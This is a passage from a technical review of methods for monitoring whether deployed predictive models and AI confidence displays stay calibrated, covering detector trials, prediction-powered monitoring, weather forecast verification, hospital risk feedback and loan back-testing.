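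ADWIN detected the change faster than PITMonitor and had fewer false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the chance of a false alarm over its lifetime. Its 0.9% false alarm rate covers only the 2,500 observations before the change. At that rate, about 30% of unchanged streams would have had a false alarm after 100,000 observations, whereas PITMonitor's limit is 5% however long it runs. A team that can tolerate an occasional false alarm would still do better with ADWIN on data like these.

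The remaining four detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams, but all seven ran on default settings, so these rates are weak evidence about the methods themselves. The Page–Hinkley test, a form of CUSUM chart, had the highest rate, at 99.6%, so its default threshold evidently didn't suit this data. Four of the seven detectors also need yes-or-no inputs, so Farran recorded whether each error was larger than the median error in training. These four might do better on a confidence display, where each answer is already either right or wrong.

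The trial also leaves out the case where PITMonitor should have the clearest advantage, in which confidence changes but accuracy doesn't. Detectors like ADWIN usually monitor the size or frequency of errors, and a change in the data that upsets a model's calibration will generally make its errors larger too. But if a prompt edit raises the displayed confidence from 85% to 95% and accuracy stays the same, a detector that receives only errors gets the same data as before and cannot detect the edit. A developer could feed ADWIN the displayed confidence minus the outcome. ADWIN would then monitor changes in the total gap, but it would still miss a gap that had been there since launch.

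PITMonitor's estimates of when a change began were off by an average of 1.2 observations for abrupt changes, 6.8 for gradual ones and 1,839 for local ones. In another test, with three phases of increasing severity, the estimate was closer to the start of the worst phase than to the start of the change in 9,629 of 10,000 runs. A team that used the estimate to decide which past answers to recheck could therefore miss most of the affected ones.

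### The calibration CUSUM on forecasts and images

Franck and colleagues first tested their CUSUM chart on simulated forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 sets of outcomes. When the forecasts were calibrated and each time point had one outcome, the first alarm came after 225 to 234 outcomes on average, slightly later than the 200 that the chosen false alarm rate of 0.5% implies.

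In the next test, the true odds were half the forecast odds, so events forecast at 50%, for example, happened 33% of the time. The chart raised an alarm after 38 outcomes on average, and within 76 outcomes in 90% of runs. When the forecasts were too extreme (γ = 1/2), it took 28 outcomes on average.

These delays are very short for two reasons. First, the researchers chose a high false-alarm rate to save computing time, and a tenth of the calibrated runs also raised an alarm within about 40 outcomes. Second, each chart tested for exactly the bias in the simulation. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore what happens when the user specifies the wrong bias, which will usually happen in practice. The even spread of forecasts matters less, because when halved odds are the true bias, an outcome displayed at 90% provides on average only about a fifth less evidence than one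 in their simulation.

With three outcomes grouped at each time point, the chart detected the halved odds after fewer time points (19 instead of 38) but more outcomes (56 instead of 38). The false-alarm rate per outcome was about a third as high, because the 0.5% rate applies to each time point.

The second test returned to sorting photographs into vehicles and animals. The researchers trained a network on 40,000 images without birds or planes, and recalibrated it on images that also had none. They then monitored the network on 3,500 more images of the familiar kinds, and the chart raised no alarm. From image 3,501 on, half of the images showed birds or planes. The chart raised an alarm at image 3,533, after the network had processed about 16 images of birds or planes.

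In a comparison run, the training and recalibration images included birds and planes, and the chart raised no alarm over 7,500 images. At the chart's low intended false-alarm rate, a calibrated system had a 93% chance of raising no alarm in a run that long, so a single run without one is weak evidence that the chart achieves that rate. Franck and colleagues estimated the limit from 100,000 simulated totals, so only one of those totals should lie above it. Because the limit depends on the one or two highest totals, it will vary a good deal from one simulation to the next.

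The chart that raised the alarm tested for forecasts that were too extreme. A chart for vehicles being more common than forecast also detected the change, but a "downward" chart, for vehicles being less common, did not. These forecasts give the probability of a vehicle, not confidence in the answer, so a network that is overconfident that a plane is an animal gives too low a probability of a vehicle. The result therefore doesn't show that downward charts miss overconfidence in general.

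Franck and colleagues also note that new kinds of image may appear only occasionally, which would delay the alarm. The delay could grow disproportionately. If one image in 20 were new instead of one in two, the familiar images would keep pulling the running total back towards zero, and the total might take thousands of images to reach the limit.

### A robot that loses track of its position

Valentin tested a one-sided e-process on a simulated robot whose tracking software estimates its position from noisy distance measurements. The robot drifts slightly as it moves, but the software doesn't account for the drift, so its estimates become increasingly wrong and overconfident. At each step, the software gives an interval that should contain the robot's position along a randomly chosen direction 90% of the time. The e-process tests whether the intervals contain it less often than that.

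The trial tested the monitor in 20 runs of 500 steps at each of three drift levels. The monitor raised no alarms at half the standard drift and raised an alarm in three runs at the standard drift. Even at double the standard drift, it raised an alarm in only nine runs and missed the problem in the other 11. Among the runs with an alarm, the median alarm time was about step 330 at the standard drift and about step 143 at double that drift.

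Valentin takes the absence of alarms at half drift as a sign that false alarms are under control. That is doubtful, because the software ignored the drift in those runs too, so the monitor may have missed real problems in some of them. A test of false alarms needs many more than 20 runs, all with no drift. If a monitor had a 13% chance of a false alarm per run, it would still have a 6% chance of raising none in 20 runs.

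Valentin also checked a year of real daily temperature forecasts. A test for any mismatch between forecasts and outcomes rejected them (p = 0.001) because they consistently erred in one direction. A test for overconfidence alone, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, passed them because the stated ranges were wide enough. This was an audit of stored data, but the choice of test also matters for a monitor. If a team wants to detect only overconfidence but tests for any mismatch, it will also get alarms about other kinds of error.

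### Combining a few real outcomes with many machine-made ones

All of these trials supplied an outcome for every forecast. In deployed systems, people often have time to check only a small share of the answers, but a language model can easily judge them all. *Prediction-powered* methods estimate the error rate from the model's judgements, then correct this estimate using the answers that people have also checked.

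Suppose a machine judges 1,500 answers and marks 12% of them wrong. People check another 100 and find 20 wrong. The machine marks only 13 of the same 100 wrong, because it misses eight wrong answers and rejects one right one. Its rate on the checked answers is 7 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 7 = 19%. The standard error is about 3 points, compared with 4 points for the human checks alone. Getting the same precision without the machine would take about 174 human checks.

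The correction can also use the machine's judgements at less than full weight:

estimate = η × (machine's error rate on unchecked answers) + (human error rate on checked answers) − η × (machine's error rate on checked answers)

If the weight η (eta) is 0, only the human checks count. For any η chosen beforehand, the estimate is right on average, and a bad machine only makes it noisier. The lenient judge described earlier, which passes 96% of right answers and rejects only 25% of wrong ones, would make the estimate slightly less precise than human checks alone if η were 1. At the best weight, about 0.4, it would reduce the variance by about 9%.

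Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built a continuous monitor on this idea. At each step, the monitor receives one real outcome and 15 machine-generated ones. It computes a lower limit for the average error since deployment and raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the error rate before deployment by more than a set tolerance. The limit is valid at every step, so staff can check it continuously. Unlike the correction for audits, this method does not require the machine's error rates to stay the same, because each step includes a new human check. The checked answers must still be a random sample of current traffic.

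In the first trial, the researchers added more and more noise to images. The true average error crossed the permitted level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only real outcomes did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no real outcomes, never raised an alarm during the trial.

The other main trial used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model answering multiple-choice and similar questions. From step 200, the researchers gave it questions that a larger model had failed to answer correctly. The average error crossed the permitted level at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with the machine-made outcomes and step 530 without them, so the extra 15 judgements per step shortened the delay modestly, from about 250 steps to 220.

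Better judges shortened the delay more. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a weight that adapted to past data, the average alarm came at step 450, so the delay was about a third shorter than with human checks alone. With the weakest judge, a 3-billion-parameter model at full weight, the average alarm came at step 528, hardly earlier than with no judge. With an adaptive weight, the same model's average alarm came at step 509.

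All these delays depend on a permissive limit on false alarms. Zhang, Cai and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime by default, and a 5% limit would lengthen the delays. In a separate check on the question-answering task, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

The monitor is also slow to detect a problem that starts late, because it averages over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the error rate rises by 10 points after 1,000 stable steps and the tolerance is 2 points. The average takes another 250 steps to cross the permitted level, even without any allowance for chance. After 10,000 stable steps, it takes another 2,500. The restarted e-processes described earlier do not have this weakness.

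In both main trials the monitor tracked wrong answers rather than overstated confidence. It would therefore raise an alarm if a chatbot gave more wrong answers and lowered its displayed confidence to match, but not if displayed confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. A variant of the image trial used the squared difference between the confidence scores and the outcomes, which does depend on confidence but also rises when a well-calibrated system gets harder questions. The method could be adapted to track the total gap between displayed confidence and accuracy, though the trials did not test this. The adapted version would replace the error with (1 + d − y)/2, where d is the displayed confidence and y the outcome. This quantity lies between 0 and 1, as the method requires, and averages 0.5 when there is no gap.

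### Estimating accuracy from confidence alone

Some monitoring software estimates a system's accuracy without using outcomes. The simplest form of *confidence-based performance estimation* averages the system's confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, this average is the system's expected accuracy. For example, if a hundred answers are scored 0.9 and another hundred 0.6, about 150 of the 200 should be right, or 75%.

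Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the estimate is right on average for calibrated scores and gets more precise as the number of answers grows. They also derive confidence intervals by treating each answer as a coin toss with its own chance of being correct. Two of the four authors work for NannyML, a company whose open-source software estimates performance this way.

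Their first experiment used simulated answers, each made right with a probability equal to its confidence score, so the scores were calibrated by construction. As they shifted the mix from answers that were 89.7% right to answers that were 83.8% right, the average confidence closely followed the true accuracy. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The error bands in NannyML's software at the time were much too wide, so a user could have missed a real drop in accuracy.

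Tracking the average confidence score is useful when the mix of questions changes and the scores remain calibrated. For example, scores might be 95% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones. If hard questions grow from half of the traffic to 80%, the average score and accuracy both fall from 80% to 71%, and a team can learn of the drop the same day.

The method can't detect overstated confidence because it assumes there is none. The earlier system had an average displayed confidence of 90%, an average internal score of 82% and an accuracy of 76%. If the software estimates accuracy from the displayed confidence, it gets 90%, and the estimated total gap is 90 − 90 = 0, as it would be for any system. If it uses the internal scores instead, it gets 82%, and the estimated total gap is 8 points, which is just the display gap. The true total gap is 14 points. The estimate leaves out the other 6 points,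 the internal gap, because the method assumes that gap is zero.

A variant takes the system's accuracy at a past check and subtracts any fall in average confidence since then. If displayed confidence averaged 90% when accuracy was 76%, and now averages 85%, the estimated accuracy is 71%. This accounts for the overconfidence found at the check, but it assumes that the gap is still 14 points, so it can't detect an increase.

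The same circularity appears in the second experiment of Kivimäki and colleagues, who changed the inputs to several classifiers. In many cases, the error in the estimated accuracy rose along with the calibration error. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the systems whose displayed confidence most needs correcting.

### Warning signs while outcomes are late

For some systems, outcomes become known only after weeks or months. Customers may take weeks to report a fraudulent card payment, for example. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies seven kinds of indirect signals, or proxies, that a team can monitor in the meantime and rates how well each should detect three kinds of change.

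The *inputs* change when users ask different questions. The *relation* between inputs and outcomes changes when the same question has a new right answer. *Base rates* change when some outcomes become more common, as when fraud rises from 3% of payments to 6%.

| Proxy | Inputs | Relation | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the model's scores | Strong | None | Weak |
| Spread of the inputs | Strong | None | None |
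| The model's own uncertainty | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Disagreement between models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Complaints, overrides and manual reviews | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Forecasts from early outcomes | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Approximate outcomes from rules or other data | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

These ratings are Solozobov's own judgement. He tested only the first three proxies, on half a year of real online payments (590,540 transactions) to which he added artificial changes. Together, the three proxies detected the change in inputs, and a mixture of changes, in every monitored window. They did not detect the change in the relation when the inputs stayed the same. The test had only five monitored windows of 30 days and used a deliberately simple fraud model, so the 100% detection rate is weak evidence. The failure is more informative because it follows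 from how the method works and would occur on any data.

Suppose a tax rule changes in January. Users ask a chatbot the same questions as in December, and it gives the same answers with the same 95% confidence. The questions, answers and confidence scores look normal, so only a comparison with the new rule would show the answers are now wrong. A second chatbot would help only if it had learned the new rule. Solozobov therefore recommends periodic checks against real outcomes, whatever proxies a team uses.

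Forecasts from early outcomes can also be wrong when the speed of reporting changes. If 40% of errors are usually reported within a week, and 20 have been reported this week, a team would expect 50 in all. But if users start reporting errors faster, so that 60% are reported in the first week, the same 50 errors will produce 30 reports in that week, and the team will forecast 75. It would then wrongly conclude that accuracy had fallen.

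The most useful proxy for a confidence display is probably the simplest, the average of the displayed figures. If a new prompt or model version makes the figures jump, a chart of this average will show the change within hours, without outcome data. The chart can't show whether the new figures are too high, but the team can use it to decide when to start checking answers.

### Real shifts, linked outcomes and displays in words

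Most of the changes in these trials were large and lasted until the end of the data. Half of the photographs suddenly showed new kinds of object, and the harder questions were ones that another model had already failed. Real changes may be smaller, or may come and go. Farran expects PITMonitor to raise its alarm late or not at all when a change soon reverses. In real use, a team may not know when a bias began, so it often can't measure how late an alarm was.

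Most of the simulated streams also consisted of independent observations. In real traffic, one faulty document can produce a string of wrong answers, and users may ask different questions at weekends. A chatbot that is well calibrated on weekday questions but overconfident on weekend ones violates PITMonitor's assumptions every weekend, even if its behaviour hasn't changed since launch. Farran warns that such patterns may raise the false-alarm rate. The simulated streams can't be used to measure any such increase because they were stable before the change. The steps in the robot trial did depend on one another, but the trial was too small to measure false alarms.

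A developer can test a monitor under more realistic conditions by replaying logged answers in their original order, with outcomes for all of them. Adding 5 percentage points to each displayed confidence figure from a chosen date, up to a maximum of 99%, creates an upward bias with a known start and keeps the log's bursts and weekly patterns. The time the monitor takes to detect this bias is a better guide to its delay in real use than a simulated trial, at least for biases that arise between the model and the screen. Replaying the unaltered log shows roughly how often the monitor raises false alarms in normal use, if the log itself contains no bias.

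None of the trials monitored confidence that a chatbot expresses in words or with labels such as "High" and "Low". The monitors need a number for each answer. A team can assign a number to a label and test whether, say, at least 90% of the answers marked "High" are right. Phrases such as "it is likely that" are harder, because a person or another model has to convert each one into a probability. If the team replaces the converting model, the monitor may raise an alarm even though the chatbot's writing has not changed.

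## Records from systems in use: rain forecasts, hospital risk models and loans

The rain probabilities shown to the public are unusually easy to check because the outcome is known within days and the forecast can't affect whether it rains. But publishers may have reasons to change a probability before they show it. Hospital and loan predictions are harder to check because doctors and lenders act on them, and their actions can change the outcome.

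### The Weather Channel's figures, 2004 to 2006

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, a large American commercial forecaster. Each forecast gave the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The site didn't archive its forecasts, so the researchers saved them once a day for 14 months. They then compared the forecasts with hourly rain records from stations near 42 American cities.

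| Days ahead | Average forecast | Share of days with rain | Gap (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same day) | 23.2% | 18.0% | +5.2 |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | +3.1 |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | +1.9 |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | −1.5 |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | +5.2 |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | +2.1 |

Most of the same-day gap came from forecasts of a 20% chance of rain. The site showed that figure in 4,930 of its 17,338 same-day forecasts (28%), but it rained after only 5.5% of them. This excess of 14.5 percentage points accounts for 4.1 points of the 5.2-point gap. When same-day forecasts gave a chance between 40% and 90%, it rained about as often as forecast.

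Chance can't explain an error of that size. If 20% had been the correct probability, rain would have followed between 18.5% and 21.5% of the 4,930 forecasts in 99 samples out of 100. That range assumes independent outcomes. Cities share weather systems, so the true range is wider, but not by anything close to 14 points.

The displayed probability of rain was biased upward, so it implied too little confidence that the day would stay dry. The implied confidence was 80%, but the day stayed dry 94.5% of the time.

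The bias also depended on the season. Same-day forecasts were 8.6 points too high on average from April to September, compared with 2.9 points in the colder months. An audit covering only the colder months would have found a bias about a third as large as the summer one.

Biased forecasts can still be useful. Bickel and Kim computed a skill score, which is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the average squared error compared with always forecasting the average rate of rain. The same-day forecasts had the highest skill score, about 36%, despite having one of the two largest gaps. The eight-day forecasts scored −12%, so a user would have done better with the average rate.

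The long-range forecasts were too extreme. For forecasts made nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever probability the site gave. Yet the site gave 0% in a fifth of these forecasts and 60% in about a seventh. The 60% forecasts were at least 28 points too high, and the 0% forecasts at least 12 points too low. Much of this error cancelled out, so the average gap was only 2.1 points. Bickel and Kim point out that a distant date doesn't justify poor calibration. A forecaster who knows little about the weather nine days ahead can give probabilities close to the average rate of about 21%.

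### Were the low figures raised on purpose?

Bickel and Kim worked closely with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the company, and they give a technical explanation for the low figures. Human forecasters edited the computer's forecasts for roughly the first six days. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", but not the probability itself. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying weather variables that would fit the new description.

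The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry, and Bickel and Kim suggest that it treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. If so, when a forecaster changed a description from wet to dry, the program could lower the probability to just below the limit and no further, even when the real chance of rain was 5%. They present this as a possible cause and did not test it by running the program.

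The better-known explanation is commercial. *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) reproduces a passage in which the writer Nate Silver describes a "wet bias" in commercial forecasting. Viewers don't mind an unexpectedly sunny day, but they blame the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Silver quotes Rose, by then a former vice president of the company, as saying that with zero bias "we'd probably be in trouble".

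In an extract from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), an economics website, Silver writes that the bias at 20% is deliberate and that the company is willing to admit it. The reader summarises the practice as reporting a true 5% chance of rain as 20%.

The bias is well documented, but the claim that it is deliberate has less support. Rose's remark, which Silver quotes, gives a reason why the company might not want to remove the bias, but it doesn't describe anyone raising a number. The word "deliberate" is Silver's, and neither of the main verification studies describes a policy of raising low probabilities.

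The data also do not establish that the company turned 5% into 20%. Bickel and Kim measured how often it rained after the company displayed 20%, but they did not have the internal forecasts for those days, which may have been 5%, 12% or 20%. In the terms used for AI systems, they measured the total gap but could not divide it into a display gap and an internal gap. Outside checkers usually face this limit because publishers rarely release the forecasts they had before editing.

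The editing program could have produced the bias, and the company could also have had little reason to fix it. At the rates Bickel and Kim found, the e-process described earlier would typically raise an alarm after about 36 forecasts of 20%, or roughly four months of same-day forecasts for one city. A monitor can reveal a bias like this quickly, but correcting it still depends on someone wanting an unbiased display.

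### The missing 50%

The evidence of intent is stronger for another odd feature of the forecasts. Eight days ahead, The Weather Channel showed 60% in 4,082 forecasts and 50% in only 95. The 2008 paper reports this pattern without giving a motive. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, call it intentional and say that the company believed users would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. (PoP stands for probability of precipitation.)

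One objection to avoiding forecasts of 50% is that they are informative in a country where it rains on about a fifth of days, because 50% is more than double the usual chance of rain. Avoiding 50% makes the forecasts worse.

According to the passage that Sharp reproduces, the company rounds 50% up to 60% or down to 40%. Rounding up and down equally often would leave the average unchanged, although every rounded figure would be off by 10 percentage points. But in forecasts made eight days ahead, 60% appeared more than three times as often as 40%. Either the company mostly rounded up or the computer's forecasts were already too high, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

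### Three forecasters compared, 2008 to 2010

The 2011 study covered 12.8 million forecasts over two years at 734 stations. It compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service (the US government forecaster) and CustomWeather (which supplies forecasts to other businesses). The table shows the average forecast minus the frequency of rain, in percentage points. Cool months are October to March.

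| Forecaster | Season | 1 day ahead | 2 days ahead | 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | Cool | −1.7 | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| National Weather Service | Warm | −3.0 | −4.5 | −6.0 |
| The Weather Channel | Cool | +3.2 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| The Weather Channel | Warm | +0.6 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| CustomWeather | Cool | −3.0 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| CustomWeather | Warm | −6.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 |

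The government forecasts look too low, partly because of how the researchers read the website. The National Weather Service doesn't display a 0% chance and generally doesn't display 10% either. Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, reasonably assuming that most users would do the same. If 30% of the forecasts had been hidden 10% forecasts, this choice alone would have lowered the average forecast by 3 percentage points.

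Blanks can't explain all the low figures, because the displayed figures from 40% to 80% were also too low one day ahead. Adding 5 percentage points would have improved them. The researchers suggest that rounding was part of the cause, because a displayed 40% could mean anything from 40% to 50%.

Missing forecasts had caused a much larger error in a conference version of the study, which covered the first 12 months. In it, Bickel, Floehr and Kim reported that the government's four-day forecasts gave an average 9.7% chance of rain, while it rained 22.8% of the time, a gap of −13.1 percentage points. For the 2011 paper, they found that the service often posted no four-day figure, and that in the western region the figure was missing almost 97% of the time. They dropped the four-day forecasts from the analysis. Anyone monitoring an AI system can make the same mistake if the software stores a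 missing confidence figure as zero.

In his book, Silver calls the government forecasts "admirably well calibrated" and says that it rains 20% of the time when they give a 20% chance. Bickel and colleagues found that most of the figures were not well calibrated, although 10% and 90% were, and 20% and 30% came very close. They and Silver disagree partly because they use different standards. An error of 5 percentage points makes no difference to most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but with about half a million forecasts for each day ahead, even a small error falls outside a 99% range. The researchers also note that their range is too narrow because it doesn't account for the dependence between forecasts.

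The Weather Channel's average gaps between forecast and outcome were closer to zero than in the earlier study, but some of its individual figures were still poor. When it gave a 70% chance of rain one day ahead, it rained 84% of the time, more often than after a forecast of 80%. The conference version also found that its one-day figures of 20% and below were significantly miscalibrated. Monitoring only the average would have missed both problems. The studies covered different places and periods, so the smaller average gap is not good evidence that the company had corrected anything. The records also end in 2010, so they do not describe its current forecasts.

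Whether a forecast appears too high or too low depends on how the event is defined. CustomWeather forecast rain over a full 24 hours, and it rained at these stations on about 31% of days. The other two providers used 12-hour periods, about 22% of which had rain. The Weather Channel's forecasts averaged about 21%, so someone who checked them against 24-hour rainfall would have concluded that they were about 10 points too low.

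A formula can also bias a displayed forecast unintentionally. The Weather Channel's 12-hour figure was the highest of its hourly probabilities. If the chance of rain is 20% in each of two independent hours, the chance of rain in at least one of them is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, but the displayed figure would be 20%. This formula tends to make the displayed figure too low, so whatever raised the low figures must have outweighed this effect.

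Some errors of this kind are visible before any outcome is known. Econlib described a forecast page that gave a 60% chance of rain for the day and a 70% chance for 7 p.m. that day. If both figures refer to the same place and the day includes that hour, at least one must be wrong, since rain at 7 p.m. is rain that day. Readers suggested the harmless explanation that the site updated its hourly figures more often. A developer could similarly check whether an AI system's probabilities for related events are consistent.

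### When a hospital acts on a warning

Hospital predictions can lose calibration for reasons unrelated to the display, such as safer surgery. In the earlier example, a model gave surgical patients a 12% risk of death, but only 8% died. If safer surgery caused that gap, the simplest update multiplies every patient's odds of death by the same factor, here about 0.64, which lowers a predicted risk of 30% to 21%. This works if surgery has become safer for everyone to a similar degree. If the improvement helped mainly the sickest patients, the update will leave their predicted risks too high and make other patients' risks too low.

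Records are harder to interpret when a prediction prompts treatment. Suppose a model estimates that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Without extra care, 30 of them would develop it. Staff respond to the warnings by treating all 100 early, which prevents 10 cases. Only 20% of the patients then develop sepsis, so the model appears to overstate the risk by 10 percentage points. But its estimate was correct for what would have happened without the extra care, and the early treatment accounts for the difference.

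Recalibrating the model to the record would be a mistake here. The displayed risk would fall to 20%. If staff give early treatment only above 25%, these patients would no longer get it, and 30 in 100 would again develop sepsis. The next audit would show that the model was 10 points too low, and recalibration would raise the figure back to 30%. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, harming patients in every second round, even though each recalibration was correct for the data it used.

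Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because staff choose whom to treat. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients look ill to an experienced nurse and have a real risk of 50%, while the other 50 look well and have a real risk of 10%. The average is 30%, as the model predicted. If the nurse treats only those who look ill, auditors who check only the untreated patients will find sepsis in 10% of them and conclude that the model overstates the risk by 20 points.

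The hospital first has to decide what the displayed number means. It could be the risk with ordinary care and no warning, which a nurse needs when deciding whether to act, or the risk given everything that staff will do after seeing the warning, which a manager needs when planning beds for next week. If the warnings work, these two risks differ, so one number can't serve both the nurse and the manager.

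There are several ways to check the risk without the warning:

- *Run the model silently before launch.* The software records its predictions but shows them to nobody, so they can't affect treatment. This gives a clean measure of calibration at the start, but it can't detect drift after launch.
- *Withhold a small random share of warnings.* These patients get ordinary care, and their outcomes can be compared directly with the predictions. Detecting a 10-point error at a predicted risk of 30%, with the same false-alarm rate and power as the audits described earlier, takes about 130 patients. If the hospital withholds 5% of its warnings, it needs about 2,600 warnings to get them. An ethics committee may reasonably refuse if the warnings are already known to save lives.
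- *Record the treatment and adjust for it.* Statisticians can estimate what would have happened without treatment, but only if the records contain the reasons why staff treated some patients and not others. A nurse's impression that someone "looks ill" is often missing from them.

An easier first check is whether the rate of early treatment changed when the warnings began. If it didn't, the warnings probably prevented few cases, and an apparent overstatement of risk is probably real. If treatment rose sharply, an auditor can't tell from predictions and outcomes alone how much of the gap between them is due to model error and how much to cases that treatment prevented.

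The low figures can also look too low if staff give less care to patients whom the model rates as low risk, because some of them may get worse as a result. A model can therefore appear to overstate high risks and understate low ones purely because people followed it.

### Checking banks' default probabilities

Many banks estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. They typically sort borrowers into grades, each with its own default probability, and later compare that probability with the share of borrowers in the grade who defaulted, a check called back-testing. In the terms used for AI systems, this is a sample audit in which outcomes take a year to arrive.

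Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 borrowers to a grade with a stated default probability of 2%, so it expects 20 defaults. If borrowers default independently, there is about a 5% chance of 28 or more defaults. A supervisor might therefore question the 2% if 28 borrowers defaulted.

But borrowers don't default independently, because a recession hits many of them at once. Suppose 1% default in a good year and 3% in a bad one, and the two kinds of year are equally common. A stated risk of 2% is then right over the long run. In a bad year, though, the bank should expect 30 defaults, and the chance of at least 28 is about two-thirds. The test would raise a false alarm in about a third of years instead of one in 20.

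Adding borrowers does little to improve the estimate, because its precision depends mainly on the number of years. In this example, the default rate varies by 1 point either side of its average from year to year. After ten years, the average still has a standard error of about 0.3 points, even if the bank has millions of borrowers. Treating the 10,000 yearly records as independent would give 0.14 points, making the estimate look more than twice as precise as it is. The same problem arises with an AI system whose errors come in waves, for example after each change in a tax rule.

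Supervisors worry most about default probabilities that are too low, since a bank that underestimates its losses may hold too little capital. A one-sided test for that error does not flag a stated 2% when the true rate is 1%. The same test is suitable for detecting overstated confidence that loans will be repaid, because a default probability that is too low implies a repayment probability that is too high.

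Lending decisions also distort the record. A bank refuses many applicants with high predicted risks and never learns whether they would have repaid. Those it accepts despite a high score may have strengths that a loan officer noticed but the score doesn't reflect. If so, they default less often than predicted, and the model appears to overstate the risk, as in the case of the nurse. If the bank instead charges risky borrowers more, the higher payments may push some of them into default, making the high predictions come true.

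### A monitor for which loans, not how many

Back-testing once a year leaves long gaps, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* tests a way to check loan models every month. The models predict prepayment, which is when a borrower pays off a mortgage early, usually to refinance at a lower rate. The data cover 1.3 million loans from 1999 to 2025 and come from Freddie Mac, a large American mortgage company. The borrowers and outcomes are real, but the models were built for the study and run on past data, so the study is closer to the replayed trials described earlier than to a lender's log.

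The method starts from a straight line:

log-odds of prepayment = α + β × predicted log-odds

This is the log-odds correction described for audits, with the slope β in place of γ and the intercept α equal to the logarithm of δ. Calibrated predictions therefore have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

The slope monitor uses only which loans prepaid, given how many did. If a model gives loan A a 10% chance of prepayment and loan B a 20% chance, and exactly one of them prepays, the chance that it was B is 69% if the model is right. If the model's odds are instead twice the true odds for both loans, the true chances are 5.3% and 11.1%, but the chance that it was B is still 69%, because the error in the overall level cancels out. A slope of 0.5 would reduce that chance to 60%, a difference the monitor can detect over thousands of loans.

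A monitor that ignores errors multiplying the odds of every prediction by the same factor is useful for a mortgage lender. When interest rates fall, prepayments rise everywhere, and the lender wants to know whether it can simply raise all its predictions or has to rebuild the model. For a confidence display, such a monitor would have a serious defect, because it would miss an upward bias that affected the odds of every figure equally.

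The study therefore runs a second monitor for the level. This monitor allows an intercept of up to 0.10 in either direction, so a predicted monthly prepayment rate of 1.5% is acceptable if the true rate is between about 1.36% and 1.66%. In simulations that gradually raised the odds of prepayment by a factor of 1.8, the level monitor detected the change in almost every run, after a median of 12 months, while the slope monitor never raised an alarm.

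The main test period ran from January 2016 to August 2025. One model was retrained every January on the previous ten years of data, and the other stayed as it was in 2015. A third monitor tested for both increases and decreases in the slope.

| Result, 2016 to 2025 | Retrained each year | Unchanged since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, from groups of loans with similar predictions | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Alarm for a slope below the permitted limit | None | None |
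| Alarm for a change in slope | August 2019 (upward) | April 2018 (downward) |
| First alarm for the overall level | January 2018 | January 2018 |
| Months above the level threshold, out of 116 | 69 | 70 |

Retraining kept the slope much closer to 1 but hardly affected the level alarms. A plausible reason is that a model can't use ten years of past data to predict where interest rates will go next. Retraining on a schedule may therefore not remove the overall bias.

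The unchanged model did not trigger the slope alarm, although its slope of 0.77 means that its predictions were clearly too extreme. The alarm limit was 0.646 because it was set below the slope of 0.759 measured when the retrained model was first commissioned. The monitor therefore treated the original error as normal and could detect only a worse one, a limitation it shares with other monitors that compare a system with its own early record.

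The level alarms are also hard to interpret. The monitor adds up evidence from every possible starting month and raises an alarm at a threshold of 20, which is low for a restarted monitor that runs for years. It also assumes a slope of 1, which neither model had. In simulations with shocks that hit all loans together, it raised alarms in 64% to 100% of runs. An alarm also doesn't show whether levels are too high or too low, because the monitor tests for both at once. A team concerned about overstated confidence would need a one-sided version.

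The study registered its predictions before downloading the loan data, and some of them failed. One prediction was that an unchanged model would trigger a slope alarm and a retrained one would not. This held in the development period, from 2004 to 2015, but not in the later test. Another was that the monitor would detect a real change in at most half the time that the best rival took. The registered monitor took a median of 45 months to detect a simulated fall in slope from 1 to 0.55, while a CUSUM chart of the scores took 16. However, the CUSUM chart also raised alarms in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed. The study chose a different version of the slope monitor as its main one after the results were available, which weakens the evidence for that version.

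The most widely applicable result concerns AUC, the ranking measure called AUROC earlier, which banks often track on dashboards and which varies from month to month. The study simulated AUC with the slope held constant, using the real loans and the real number of prepayments each month. For the retrained model, the simulation reproduced 78% of the variance in AUC in the development period and 70% in the later one. Most of the variation in that model's AUC could therefore have occurred without any change in how its predictions related to prepayment.

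### Finding the cause of a gap

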